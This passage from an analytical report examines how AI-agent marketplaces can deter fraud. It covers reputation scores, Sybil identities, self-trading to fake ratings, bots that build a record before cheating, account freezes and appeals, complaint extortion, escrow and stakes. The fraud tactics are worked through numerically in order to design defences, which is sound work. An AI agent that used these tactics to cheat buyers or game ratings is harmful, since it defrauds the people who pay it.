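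Gatta and colleagues prove that fraud is more tempting when more of an agent's reputation survives it, provided each level of reputation is worth the same however much survives. That condition may not hold in a complete market, since agents that can keep a damaged name will also value a good one differently. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether there is more fraud in a market where agents can keep a damaged name or in one where they must restart. Their numerical solutions do point the same way as the proof, since a forced restart generally made cheating profitable over a smaller range of reputations.

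In an open market, an operator can keep its old name or take a new one, and it will keep the old name if that is worth more. A score that reacts slowly gives the operator a reason to stay with the old name, and a very harsh score only makes it switch sooner. Once a fraud has made the old name worth less than a new one, punishing the old name further has no effect on the operator.

The outcome then depends on the cost of starting again. With β = 0.90 and reputations that hardly change, the freight-booking agent from the earlier baseline earns 6% of its weekly volume v when honest, which is worth 0.6v in total. It can steal 70% of one week's volume. A new name attracts $10 of business a week.

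If a new name costs $50, as in the baseline, a restarted agent stays honest and cheating pays only above $446 a week.

If a new name costs $1, the restarted agent does better by stealing $7 of its first $10, buying another name for $1 and repeating this. It makes $6 a week, worth $60 in total and $54 at the time of the original fraud. Cheating is now worth 0.7v − 1 + 54, or 0.7v + 53, which is more than 0.6v at any volume. For a seller with $300 of weekly business, honesty is still worth $180, but the value of cheating rises from $165 to $263.

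| Cost of a new name | Weekly business above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| $50 | $446 |
| $20 | $146 |
| $10 | $46 |
| $6.30 or less | Any amount |

In Gatta and colleagues' units, these costs range from 0.05 down to 0.0063, and the $1 name costs 0.001. The calculation assumes that each new name brings in $10 of business, no matter how many earlier names were used to cheat. Real buyers would learn to avoid new names, so honest newcomers would lose business too.

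### Trading with oneself

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can't choose their partners, so a newcomer's dues go to somebody else. But in an agent marketplace, an operator can open a buyer account and a seller account and have them trade with each other. The buyer pays, the seller delivers nothing or something trivial, the buyer leaves a perfect rating, and the money returns to the operator by another route.

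Tern needed ten weeks and forty sales to reach its higher income. At the average x402 fee, forty payments between the operator's own wallets would cost about ten cents. If buyers can't tell these payments from real sales, the operator avoids both the ten weeks at $24 and the $360 loss meant to deter the fraud. Any newcomer penalty that an operator can end using its own accounts fails in the same way.

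Some of the circular x402 payments described earlier may be of this kind, though others may have been tests, and a payment doesn't create a rating by itself. On the ERC-8004 registries, an operator can rate its own agent from a new wallet without making circular payments.

A 3% marketplace commission would raise the cost of forty fake $10 sales to $12, still far below $360. Raising the cost to $360 would require a 90% commission, which would also apply to every honest sale.

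### How EigenTrust traces trust to its source

If fake ratings are easy to produce, a score has to depend on who gave each rating. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a well-known method for file-sharing networks that gives more weight to ratings from agents with high scores.

Each agent i uses its own experience to score every partner j, subtracting bad transactions from good ones and replacing any negative result with zero. It then divides each score by the total to get cᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that goes to j. These shares add up to 1. An agent that reports perfect sales with only one partner gives that partner a share of 1, whether it invents one sale or a thousand.

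The system then passes trust along these shares. In each round, an agent's new score is the sum of what the others pass to it, each in proportion to its own current score. Repeating this gives weight to friends, then to friends of friends, and so on until the scores settle. (In matrix terms they settle on an eigenvector of the table of shares, hence the name.)

Two cheats that rate only each other would upset this, because any trust that reached them would never leave, and round by round they would absorb all of it. The method therefore returns a fixed fraction a of all trust in every round to a few agents that the designers trust in advance. If pⱼ is agent j's share of this advance trust, the full rule is

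new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (sum over i of tᵢ × cᵢⱼ) + a × pⱼ.

In a small example market with a = 0.2, the one pre-trusted buyer, the anchor, has made nine good purchases from an honest seller, Wren, and one from Tern. Wren trusts only the anchor. Tern can also trust only the anchor, or it can open a Sybil identity and have the two identities trust only each other.

| | Tern trusts the anchor | Tern and a Sybil trust each other |
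|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.556 | 0.472 |
| Wren | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| Tern | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| Tern's Sybil | – | 0.084 |

If the anchor had never bought from Tern, both of Tern's identities would score zero, however much they traded with each other. That is a large improvement over counting sales. But a single real sale gave Tern some trust, and the Sybil then more than doubled Tern's score by keeping trust inside the pair. Together the two identities hold five times the trust that flows into the pair each round, and at a = 0.05 they would hold twenty times as much as flows in. Raising a limits this, but it also ties every score more closely to the anchors' opinions.

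Someone has to choose the anchors, and a cheat that becomes one can direct trust wherever it likes. An honest seller that no trusted buyer has tried scores zero, so newcomers can get started only if buyers occasionally choose sellers with that score. The method also replaces negative results with zero, so it can't distinguish a seller that has cheated a buyer from one the buyer has never dealt with. This removes one motive for whitewashing, but it also discards the evidence of fraud.

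EigenTrust also does not protect against an agent that earns trust honestly before it cheats. Tern's one sale to the anchor was real, and forty more like it would legitimately raise Tern's score until it started cheating.

### Which scores Sybil identities can defeat

Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* whether any score could be immune to such tricks. They represented a market as a network in which each link shows how much one agent trusts another. An attacker can split itself into any number of identities and invent any links among them, but it can't invent trust from agents it doesn't control. A score is *Sybil-proof* if adding these identities and links never helps the attacker.

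Cheng and Friedman call a score *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on the names attached to them. A plain average and the beta score are both symmetric. Cheng and Friedman prove that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones, such as a score that is the same for everybody.

To prove this, suppose Wren has the best score in the market and Tern wants to match it. Tern's operator creates a false copy of the entire market, with one Sybil for every agent and the same links among the Sybils as among the real agents. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric formula ignores names, so it gives Wren's copy, which Tern's operator controls, the same score as Wren. An actual attacker would rarely need to copy a whole market, but the proof shows that no symmetric formula can prevent this attack.

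The remaining option is to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer's own past dealings or a chosen set of anchors. One such score assigns each link a capacity and rates a seller by the largest flow of trust that can reach it from the buyer. If the only link from the honest market to Tern has a capacity of 10, no identity behind that link can score more than 10, even if Tern's Sybils declare unlimited trust in one another.

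This *maximum-flow* score stops an attacker from raising its own value, but not from improving its rank. Suppose Tern scores 10 and Wren scores 13, with 5 of Wren's points passing through Tern. If Tern withdraws its trust in Wren, Wren falls to 8 and Tern moves ahead. Cheng and Friedman show that a score based only on the best single path prevents both. A rival that depends on a path through Tern can't score higher than Tern, so Tern gains no rank by cutting the path. However, a seller with twenty independent recommendations scores no better than one with only the best of them.

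Scores must start from a trusted point, but that isn't enough. EigenTrust starts from one, and Tern's Sybil still doubled its score. A Sybil-proof score also doesn't limit the total damage. In the maximum-flow example, a hundred Sybils behind Tern's link can each score 10 when a buyer checks them one at a time. A market that lets each of them take $10 in advance could lose $1,000 through a link that justified only $10 of trust. To prevent this, the market would have to deduct the trust already in use along each link before accepting another order.

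### One identifier per person

Whitewashing and Sybil attacks both depend on one operator being able to get more than one identifier. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once per *arena*, meaning a marketplace or a group of marketplaces that share records. An intermediary checks who is applying and refuses second requests, but it never learns which identifier belongs to whom.

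They explain the method with an analogy to an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with its real name. The intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, which the applicant takes out as proof of the intermediary's approval.

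A *blind signature* lets the intermediary sign a number without seeing it. In the RSA version, the intermediary signs a number m by raising it to a secret power d, and anyone can check the result with a public power e. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The applicant picks a random number r and sends m × rᵉ, which hides m. The intermediary returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ. Because the two powers cancel, this equals mᵈ × r, and the applicant divides by r to get a valid signature on m. The intermediary could still guess who owns an identifier by watching which one appears just after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

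With these identifiers, players can go back to the mild punishment that worked for fixed names. Newcomers get full trust, only players who break the rules lose anything, and the market reaches nearly full cooperation even if players differ in wealth. For Tern, a fraud would now mean exclusion from the arena instead of ten slow weeks. At β = 0.95 the loss rises from $274 to $1,140, and the largest prepaid order that Tern would fill honestly rises from about $685 to $2,850. The identifier doesn't deter an operator that was about to leave anyway.

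The scheme also weakens when people lend or sell their identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to do so, since the same credentials would give access to the rest of their lives. That argument is weaker for firms, because an operator can register a second company and qualify for a second identifier unless the intermediary traces the owners. The rule must also apply to operators rather than agents, because one firm may have good reasons to run fifty agents. Those agents would then share a record, so a fault in one would damage the reputations of the other forty-nine.

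A marketplace could instead use ordinary identity checks and keep operators' real names on file. A defrauded buyer, or the platform on its behalf, could then sue. With a blind identifier, the marketplace can only exclude a cheat, because not even the intermediary can identify them. But keeping names on file also lets the platform see who buys what, and a furniture importer, for example, may not want to reveal which suppliers it is investigating. Honest operators also risk having the file leaked or misused.

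Identity checks discourage honest people. Friedman and Resnick cite a newspaper report about an online support group of some 400 parents of premature babies. After discovering that one member had deceived the others, the group agreed to give personal details to a coordinator who could verify that they were parents. Some newcomers found the atmosphere of suspicion off-putting, and many existing members stopped posting.

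Making the identifier optional doesn't fully protect anonymity. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, players defect against anyone who doesn't use one, so everyone does. An operator that can't pass the check, perhaps because its country issues no credentials that the intermediary accepts, could enter the marketplace but would find no customers.

Deciding how much one identifier should cover involves a similar trade-off. If it covers every agent marketplace, a cheat can't move to another with a clean record, but anyone can link all of an operator's dealings. Separate identifiers for translation and for supplier reports would stop others from linking those activities, but would let each operator commit one fraud in each.

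A marketplace could require a once-only identifier only from agents whose prepaid orders exceed a set limit, leaving small sales open to anyone. The limit has to account for Sybil identities, though. If each unverified agent may hold $20 of unchecked orders, an operator with 500 such agents could take up to $10,000 at once, provided it found enough buyers.

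## Freezing accounts and hearing appeals

A drop in an agent's reputation score protects only the buyers who arrive afterward. Until the score drops, the agent can keep taking orders on its good record. A *freeze-and-appeal rule* suspends an agent's account or funds on suspicion of wrongdoing and lets the agent contest the suspension.

There is no standard set of rules for freezing accounts and hearing appeals. A marketplace has to decide what triggers a freeze, such as a number of complaints, a sudden jump in sales or a failed spot check. It also has to decide what to freeze. Blocking new deals protects future buyers, while holding funds protects buyers who have already paid. Locking the score stops the operator from repairing it with fake ratings while the case is open. Someone then has to rule on the evidence and may restore the account, refund buyers, cut the score or close the account.

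### Some published procedures

Abba Baba, a marketplace where agents sell services to one another, freezes individual payments. Under its *Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), the buyer locks the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money by fixed rules. If the buyer disputes the delivery in time, the money stays locked while an AI system compares the seller's evidence with the agreed terms. The system can refund the buyer, pay the seller or split the money. Its ruling is final, with no manual appeal, though the company may pay compensation separately in extreme cases. The company plans a human panel for disputes above $10,000.

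By default, the buyer has five minutes after delivery to complain, and the longest possible window is 24 hours. That may be enough time to report a file that won't open. But a buyer of one of Tern's supplier reports wouldn't find out it was fabricated until weeks after the contract had paid Tern.

The scoring is lenient too. A seller gains one point for each accepted delivery and loses three when the buyer wins a refund, so a seller that loses a dispute on every fifth deal still has a net gain of one point over five deals. The AI system also gives agents with higher scores a slight benefit of the doubt, which helps a bot that earned its score in order to cheat.

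Abba Baba's *Dispute Resolution*, an undated page from the company's test phase, describes a different procedure, in which a person reviews every dispute. An agent found at fault loses so much of its score that it effectively disappears from search results.

*AI transparency*, from another agent marketplace, Agoragentic, explains that once enough users flag a listing, a language model assesses it, and a low enough score can suspend the listing automatically. In payment disputes the model's role is only advisory, and money moves only under a fixed recovery rule or by a human administrator's decision. Suspended sellers can write to the support address, but Agoragentic doesn't guarantee a formal appeal or a response deadline unless a contract requires it.

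Marketplaces for human sellers can freeze much more. Upwork, which connects freelancers with clients, may suspend an account for suspicious activity and hold its funds for 90 to 180 days, according to Terms.Law's *Marketplace Platform Account Suspension Demand Letters* (2025), a guide from a law practice. According to Microsoft, users in the European Union who lose an appeal over a Microsoft Store or Minecraft Marketplace decision can take it to a certified out-of-court body, though both sides have to engage in good faith.

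### What a freeze saves

The amount an agent can take between its first bad deal and the market's reaction is

loss = deals per hour × value per deal × delay in hours.

Suppose an agent sells market data at 50 cents a query and answers 200 queries an hour. If it starts inventing the data and buyers keep trusting its score for two days, they lose $4,800. Freezing its account after 15 minutes cuts the loss to $25.

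Freezing an account quickly can also deter the fraud. If honest data costs the seller 40% of the price, as Tern's reports do, inventing it brings in an extra $40 an hour. If starting again under a new name would cost the operator $360 in lost income, as it cost Tern, a freeze within nine hours makes the fraud unprofitable. Even if the operator is leaving the marketplace for good, the freeze limits how much it can take.

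The delay includes the time a buyer needs to notice the fraud, which a freeze can't shorten. Buyers of market data may notice within minutes, while Tern's customers may need weeks. A freeze also can't undo a single large fraud, such as the one on Tern's $1,000 order, if the operator already has the money.

Holding payments after each sale helps in both cases. If the platform pays sellers after two days and a freeze stops all pending payments, the data seller gains nothing from a fraud discovered within two days. Protecting Tern's customers in the same way would require holding payments for several weeks, and an honest seller would have to cover its own costs in the meantime.

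### When half the frozen accounts are honest

A fast trigger has to act on little evidence. Suppose 5% of sellers are cheating, and the trigger freezes 90% of them but also 5% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 sellers, it freezes 45 cheats and about 48 honest sellers, so about half of the frozen accounts belong to honest sellers.

| Sellers cheating | Honest sellers caught by mistake | Cheats frozen, per 1,000 sellers | Honest sellers frozen | Honest share of frozen accounts |
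|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 1% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |

Bots that cooperate first make the problem worse. Until such a bot defects, it behaves like an honest seller, so a trigger based on conduct can't detect it. If 5% of sellers intend to cheat one day, far fewer will be cheating in any particular week, and the market may be closer to the third row than the first.

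Repeated checks increase an honest seller's risk of being frozen by mistake. If the trigger runs every week and its mistakes are independent, a 5% error rate gives that seller a 40% chance of at least one freeze in ten weeks.

Appeals can correct many of these mistakes. Suppose every seller in the first row appeals, and the reviewer frees 90% of the honest sellers and, by mistake, 10% of the cheats. About 5 honest sellers and 40 cheats then stay frozen, so the honest share of frozen accounts falls from 51% to about 10%. The reviewer needs evidence that the trigger didn't use, because the same language model rereading the same complaint will probably repeat its mistake.

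An established honest seller like Tern loses $60 of profit for each week it waits for a ruling, so if appeals take two weeks, 47.5 such sellers lose $5,700 in total. Counting only that lost profit, the freeze is worthwhile if the 45 cheats would otherwise have taken more than about $127 each.

A very slow appeal gives honest sellers a reason to whitewash. At β = 0.95 per week, Tern's old name is worth $1,200 and a new one $911. If Tern is sure to win its appeal, the old name is worth $929 with a five-week wait. A six-week wait lowers that to $882, so Tern would do better to start again under a new name. It could also trade under a new name while it appeals, and return to the old one if it wins.

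An appeal fee can discourage guilty sellers from appealing. Getting the old name back at once is worth $289 more to Tern than starting again under a new one. An honest Tern with a 90% chance of winning would pay up to $260 to appeal, while a guilty one with a 10% chance would pay at most $29. But a fee of $30 would also shut out an honest newcomer whose name is worth only $20 more than a new one.

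Refunding the fee to sellers who win their appeals solves much of this. The newcomer would lose the fee only one time in ten, so it would pay up to $180 to appeal. A guilty Tern would lose the fee nine times in ten, so it would stop appealing once the fee reached about $32. If it had another $1,000 prepaid order to fake, it would keep appealing until the fee reached about $111.

### Punishing on noisy evidence

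Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed punishment under unreliable evidence in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, competing firms secretly agree to keep output low so that prices stay high. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak.

To keep the agreement going, the firms all compete normally for a fixed number of periods whenever the price drops below a trigger level, and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price must be due to weak demand. They still carry out this punishment, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

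The same logic applies to a freeze. Suppose Tern sells ten reports a week for a profit of $60. An honest week leads to a freeze 5% of the time, and a week of cheating 90% of the time. Each freeze lasts T weeks, and Tern can't change its name. The value of an honest Tern, V, is then

V = 60 + β(0.95V + 0.05βᵀV).

A week of cheating raises the chance of a freeze by 85 percentage points, so it costs Tern 0.85β(1 − βᵀ)V. This is also the largest extra gain that the freeze can deter. At β = 0.95 per week, the results are:

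| Length of freeze | Value of an honest Tern | Largest extra gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $1,146 | $46 |
| 2 weeks | $1,098 | $86 |
| 4 weeks | $1,020 | $153 |
| 10 weeks | $869 | $282 |
| Permanent | $615 | $497 |

Faking an ordinary week's ten reports brings Tern an extra $40, so a one-week freeze is enough to deter it. Faking the hundred-report order brings an extra $400, and deterring that would take a freeze of about 23 weeks. But freezes that long would cut the value of an honest Tern from $1,200 to about $724. A limit on order size would prevent the same fraud at a much lower cost to honest sellers.

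More accurate evidence improves both results. If only 1% of honest weeks led to a freeze, a two-week freeze would leave an honest Tern worth $1,178 and deter defections that gain up to $97.

Green and Porter's result also implies that a reviewer has to decide appeals on evidence about the disputed job, such as whether the company number in a supplier report exists. If the market works well, nearly all sellers are honest, and a reviewer who reasons from that fact will grant almost every appeal. The freeze then stops deterring anyone.

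### Forgiving sellers with bad records

If mistakes are common and exclusion is permanent, a market can run out of acceptable sellers. *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism* (Binmad and Li, 2017) simulated a market with 50 sellers and 100 buyers over 2,000 periods. Each period, the program randomly chose up to 20 sellers to mark as defective, which lowered their reputations.

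In the strict version of the market, buyers refused any seller whose reputation had fallen below zero. They could search for another seller up to three times, at a cost each time, before giving up. In the forgiving version, buyers could deal with such a seller up to twice if its "forgiveness value" was high enough. With 20 defective sellers, the forgiving market completed up to 50% of all possible trades, compared with 22% in the strict one.

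This is weak evidence for forgiving bots that cheat on purpose. The program chose defective sellers at random each period, so a seller with a bad record was no more likely than any other to fail next time, and buyers lost nothing by ignoring the record. Binmad and Li also drew the five ingredients of the forgiveness value (intent, history, apology, severity and importance) at random, so the simulation can't show whether these ingredients identify sellers that deserve another chance.

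A strategic seller could exploit some of them. The formula for intent uses the seller's success rate, both overall and with the buyer it wronged. If a bot serves one buyer honestly fifty times and then cheats that buyer, its intent score is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as an accident. An apology is no better as evidence, because a program can apologize without giving anything up.

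### Complaints as a weapon

Once complaints can freeze an account, people who haven't been harmed have a reason to file them. Suppose three complaints freeze a seller for a week. A rival could buy three of Tern's reports for $30, complain about all of them and cost Tern $60 of profit. If complaining also earns a refund, the attack costs the rival almost nothing. Buyers can also demand money by threatening to complain, and Abba Baba expressly forbids them to threaten a dispute to get a lower price.

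*Decentralizing Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms*, by Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang, analyses a similar form of extortion on sites for human buyers, in which a buyer purchases a product, posts a bad review and demands money to remove it. The paper cites research that found about 26,000 victims of attempted blackmail in a single product category on China-based marketplaces over six months of 2012. In one court case, a buyer extorted five times the price of a laptop.

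In their model, the seller can pay, ignore the demand or report the review to the platform at a cost c. The platform rules promptly with probability γ and recognises a malicious review with probability δ. If reporting is a credible threat, the highest ransom the seller will pay is

(1 − γδ) × (damage from the review) + c.

A mediocre complaints procedure can raise the ransom. Suppose a bad review does $100 of damage when buyers know that the platform removes nothing, and that reporting it costs the seller $20. Without a useful procedure, the ransom is $100. Now let the platform rule promptly in 30% of cases and recognise 70% of malicious reviews, so that γδ = 0.21. Buyers take the reviews that remain more seriously, because the platform has removed some of the false ones. If each remaining review now does $110 of damage, the ransom rises to about $107. If the platform reached 90% on both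 measures, the ransom would be only about $44, even if a remaining review did $125 of damage. (These dollar amounts illustrate the formula and don't come from the paper.)

The paper compares this procedure with one that Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace, introduced after sellers complained about blackmail. A seller can remove a review at once, and the platform later checks whether the removal was justified. If it wasn't, the platform restores the review and fines the seller.

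If the fine is too small, sellers remove genuine complaints as well. The minimum is 1 − γ times the damage that a genuine bad review would do, or $98 if that damage is $140 and γ is 0.3. If the fine is too large, about $303 in the same example, sellers won't risk removing even a malicious review, because the platform may misjudge the case. A $98 fine lowers the ransom to about $41, from $107 under the ordinary procedure. The published version, *Improving Dispute Resolution in Two-sided Platforms*, adds a case in which a late ruling still undoes part of the damage and a smaller fine is enough.

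Under this rule the platform's rulings still need to be accurate, but they no longer need to be fast. That helps against blackmail but is dangerous with a bot that cooperates first and defects later. The data seller could delete every genuine complaint, keep taking $100 an hour while the platform investigated, and leave after two days with $4,800, before it had to pay the fine of $98 for each complaint. The rule needs a deposit that the seller can't withdraw before the fine is due.

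A guilty seller can use an appeal in the same way if appealing lifts the freeze. If the freeze stays in place, an honest seller can't trade until the ruling. As a compromise, the platform can let the seller keep trading but hold its new payments until then. An honest seller is then paid late, and a cheat that loses the appeal gets no money from fraud it committed while waiting.

### Charging for false accusations

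A platform can also make false complaints expensive. Li, Martin and Zhang's *Design of a Multiagent-based E-Marketplace to Secure Service Trading on the Internet* proposes an arbitrator agent that charges whichever side is in the wrong. Each side normally pays a small fee per deal. If one side proves misconduct with digitally signed messages, the other pays a larger sum. A buyer that makes a false accusation pays both the price and the larger sum, and the seller gets the full price.

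Some claims have no such proof, as when a buyer says nothing arrived and the seller says it sent the report. The arbitrator then has the two agents repeat the deal through it so it can see every message. An agent that misbehaves during the repeat pays double. If both behave, the deal goes through at the larger fee for each side.

On a $10 order with a normal fee of 20 cents and a larger one of $2, an accusation that can't be proved, followed by a repeat of the deal without problems, costs each side an extra $1.80. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, neither cheating nor making a false accusation is an agent's best choice. But they count only what an agent gains or loses from the deal itself, and a rival might be willing to pay $1.80 to cost Tern the same amount. This attack would not damage Tern's reputation, because the arbitrator records a completed repeat as a good deal.

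That protection also helps sellers that cheat. Suppose Tern sends nothing at first and delivers an honest report only if the buyer complains. It saves $4 when the buyer stays silent and loses $1.80 when the buyer complains, so cheating is profitable unless more than about 69% of buyers complain. Tern's record stays perfect either way. In the proof's model, every buyer complains when doing so is worthwhile, so this problem doesn't arise.

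The method also requires jobs that an agent can repeat at almost no cost and that a third party can check. Data storage and much computing meet these requirements better than research or advice does.

### Paying for honest reports

All these procedures depend on reports from victims, but a buyer gains little by warning others. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) proposes paying for reports. Agents buy information about a possible partner from a broker and sell the broker a report after the deal. The broker pays for a report only if it matches the next report about the same agent.

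This assumes that conduct tends to persist. If a bad deal is more likely than not to be followed by another bad one, and a good deal by another good one, a truthful report is most likely to match the next report. Telling the truth remains more profitable than lying as long as fewer than half of all reports are false.

The scheme works poorly against an agent that cheats only occasionally. If Tern fabricates one report in ten at random, a buyer who honestly reports a fake gets paid only when the next buyer reports one too, which happens about 10% of the time. A false "good" report would earn the payment 90% of the time. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later reports can fix this if the seller's past conduct doesn't affect its future conduct and the buyer knows how often the seller is honest. The scheme works better against a bot that starts defecting and doesn't stop. But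 if the bot cheats once and disappears, no later report will arrive to confirm the victim's complaint.

A simulation tested the scheme with 5,000 agents and ten brokers. Each agent cooperated 88% of the time after cooperating in its last game and 40% of the time after defecting, so the condition about persistent conduct held by design. The reputation service prevented about 40% of the games in which an agent would have defected. Ten percent of the agents always lied in their reports, and another 10% lied half the time. Both groups eventually ran out of the special currency that pays for reports and lost access to the service.

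Two agents that collude can defeat the scheme, because one can submit false praise for the other. The simulation also didn't include value imbalance, since every game had the same stakes. Even honest extra reports may help less than expected. Fradkin warns in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that inducing people to write more reviews may not help a market.

The agents in this simulation and in Binmad and Li's followed fixed scripts and didn't look for ways to exploit the rules. Neither simulation included a freeze that a seller could appeal. Both Li and colleagues and Papanastasiou and colleagues tested their procedures only mathematically. Researchers have tried two related rules on language-model agents that trade, a complaint-based penalty called CARP and a form of mediation. To test freeze-and-appeal itself, researchers would have to let sellers time their frauds, file false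 complaints and appeal when guilty, and measure how often the reviewer was wrong and how long each ruling took.

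## Stakes and escrow

A freeze can't recover the $1,000 that Tern's operator has already taken. But if someone holds money before the work starts, the operator can lose money by cheating even if it never trades again.

In *escrow*, a third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's payment until somebody accepts the delivery. A *stake* is money the seller deposits and loses if somebody establishes misconduct. A *warrant* is a stake on one specific claim, such as "this company number is in the public register", and the buyer gets the money if the claim proves false.

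| | Whose money | Who must establish what | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow (ERC-8183) | The buyer's | The evaluator must approve the work | The buyer gets a refund after the deadline |
| Stake | The seller's | A buyer, auditor or platform must prove misconduct | The seller keeps the stake |
| Warrant | The seller's | A buyer must challenge the claim and a checker must find it false | The seller keeps the warrant and the buyer loses the challenge fee |

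The last column matters most for work that is hard to judge. Escrow rules differ there, with silence favouring the seller on Abba Baba but not under ERC-8183.

### What escrow covers

Suppose a contract holds the $1,000 payment for Tern's large order until the evaluator approves the work. Honest work still earns Tern $600. Fabricated reports now earn $1,000 only if the evaluator approves them, so honest work earns more on average as long as the evaluator approves fewer than 60% of fabricated reports.

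But an honest Tern must spend $400 on the reports before it gets paid. The buyer can release part of the money at the start, but a cheat keeps that part. With $200 released early, cheating earns less than honest work only if the evaluator passes fewer than half of the fakes. With $400 released, which covers all of Tern's costs, the evaluator must pass fewer than a third.

Eight R's self-published *Incentive Alignment in Trustless Economies* simulated a market of this kind, with arbitration, appeals and early release of up to 20% of the escrow. Although the simulated agents learned from experience, 33.7% of projects ended in dispute, compared with 28.9% in a version with lawsuits, credit scores and professional licences. The simulation assumes that nobody colludes, so it offers little evidence about bribed arbiters.

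Escrow also can't hold money that the seller needs for the job. Crapis and colleagues give the example of a client who hires an agent to exchange one digital token for another. The contract holds the agent's fee but forwards the client's capital to the agent, which must deposit the new tokens before it can submit the work. If the agent keeps the capital and submits nothing, the client recovers only the fee. The freight-booking agent from earlier sections also needs its clients' money to pay carriers. For jobs like these, the client's protection has to come from the seller's own money.

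### How large a stake has to be

In Gatta and colleagues' model, a seller stakes a share S of the business it handles and loses the whole stake if it defects. With their baseline values and a limit of $1,000 of business a week, an honest seller earns a 6% fee, while a cheat takes 70% and pays $50 to start again.

Consider a single week at a volume of v dollars, with no cost for locking up the stake. Cheating brings in (0.7 − S)v − 50 and honesty brings in 0.06v. Cheating therefore gains

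(0.64 − S)v − 50.

At the maximum volume, the one-week gain from defecting is zero when S = 0.59. A seller that forfeits a $590 stake to steal $700 has $60 left after paying $50 for a new identity, the same as its honest fee. At lower volumes the fixed $50 is a larger share of the volume, so a 59% stake removes the one-week gain at every volume.

This calculation ignores everything after the first week. At β = 0.90, and with reputations that hardly change, the fees of an honest seller at the maximum volume are worth $600 in total. A cheat gets $700, pays $50, and has a restarted business worth $5.40, which makes $655.40 before it loses its stake. A stake of $55.40, or about 6%, makes the two equal. (This figure is calculated from the model's formula and does not appear in the paper.)

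The two results differ by $534.60, the value of the later fees that the cheat gives up ($540 from the old business less $5.40 from the new one). The 59% stake has to be large enough to deter the fraud without those fees. *AME* (2026), a paper on rewarding contributors to generative AI, also derives a smaller required stake when the loss of future income is larger.

The 6% figure applies to a cheat that never rebuilds its reputation. If the cheat instead returns to the maximum volume after n weeks, with no income in between, the required stake is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

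| Weeks until the cheat is back at full volume | Stake needed at β = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 12% |
| Never | 6% |

The 6% stake also depends on every fraud being proven. *AME* multiplies the lost income by the chance of detection. With the same correction here, the stake has to rise from 6% to 13% if one fraud in ten goes unproven, and to 70% if half do, assuming that a cheat that escapes detection keeps both its stake and its reputation.

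An operator that has secretly decided to leave isn't deterred by the loss of later fees or the $50 price of a new identity. Deterring it takes a stake of 64%, however good its record is. A marketplace that lowers the stake to 6% for sellers with long records gives up its protection against bots that build a record in order to leave with other people's money.

The stake must also stay locked after the seller's last job until buyers have had time to discover fraud, which takes weeks for Tern's supplier reports. The stake has to cover all the business that buyers haven't yet checked, so it must be larger when fraud takes longer to discover.

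### The cost of locking up money

Staking makes honest trade slightly less profitable because the seller loses whatever it could have earned with the staked money. Let a be that loss per staked dollar per week. The stake needed to remove the one-week gain from defecting then rises from 0.59 to 0.59/(1 − a), or about 0.61 at a = 0.03.

Over a longer period, a seller that stays honest loses a every week for each staked dollar, which is worth a/(1 − β) in total, while a cheat loses the dollar itself. If a is below 1 − β, the stake costs the cheat more than it costs the honest seller, so a higher stake makes cheating less tempting at every volume. If a is above 1 − β, a higher stake can reduce the value of honesty by more than it reduces the value of cheating.

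For example, take a patient seller with β = 0.97, free re-entry and a = 0.05, and keep the other baseline values.

| | No stake | 30% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of honesty at $1,000 a week | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Value of cheating at $1,000 a week | $926 | $529 |
| Weekly business below which cheating pays | $174 | $118 |

For a seller doing $1,000 a week, the stake reduces the advantage of honesty over cheating from $1,074 to $971, so cheating becomes more tempting but honesty is still much more profitable. Small sellers did better by cheating without the stake, but with it they gain less from cheating, and some switch to honesty. The stake therefore narrows the range of sales volumes at which cheating pays.

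Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations don't change, a higher stake never enlarges this range if a is below the fee and the stake is smaller than what a cheat can take. Under these conditions, the cost of the stake is always less than the fee. When they solved the full model for values of a from 0.01 to 0.075, higher stakes generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating was optimal.

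Without the restrictions, a stake could make honest work unprofitable. If competition pushed the fee down to 3% while locked money cost 5% a week, any stake above 60% would do so. Gatta and colleagues leave that case to future research.

A cost of 5% a week is extreme. Locking up money that could earn 10% a year costs about 0.2% a week, far below 1 − β for every weekly β in this example and the baseline. The problem is more realistic for operators that must borrow at very high rates.

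Gatta and colleagues suggest lowering the cost of locking up stakes by paying interest on them or accepting assets with few other uses. But if nobody wants the asset, losing it may cost a cheat little.

Gatta and colleagues show that raising the stake never increases the optimal effort of a seller that always stays honest, and may reduce it. The stake makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, so the seller has less reason to invest in its rating. They recommend the smallest stake that still deters fraud.

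### A warrant on one claim

In *Proposal*, Van Alstyne (2020) suggested guarantees of this kind for social media advertisements. Anyone who disputes an advertisement pays a non-refundable fee that covers the cost of an independent fact-checker, who judges the dispute instead of the platform or the government.

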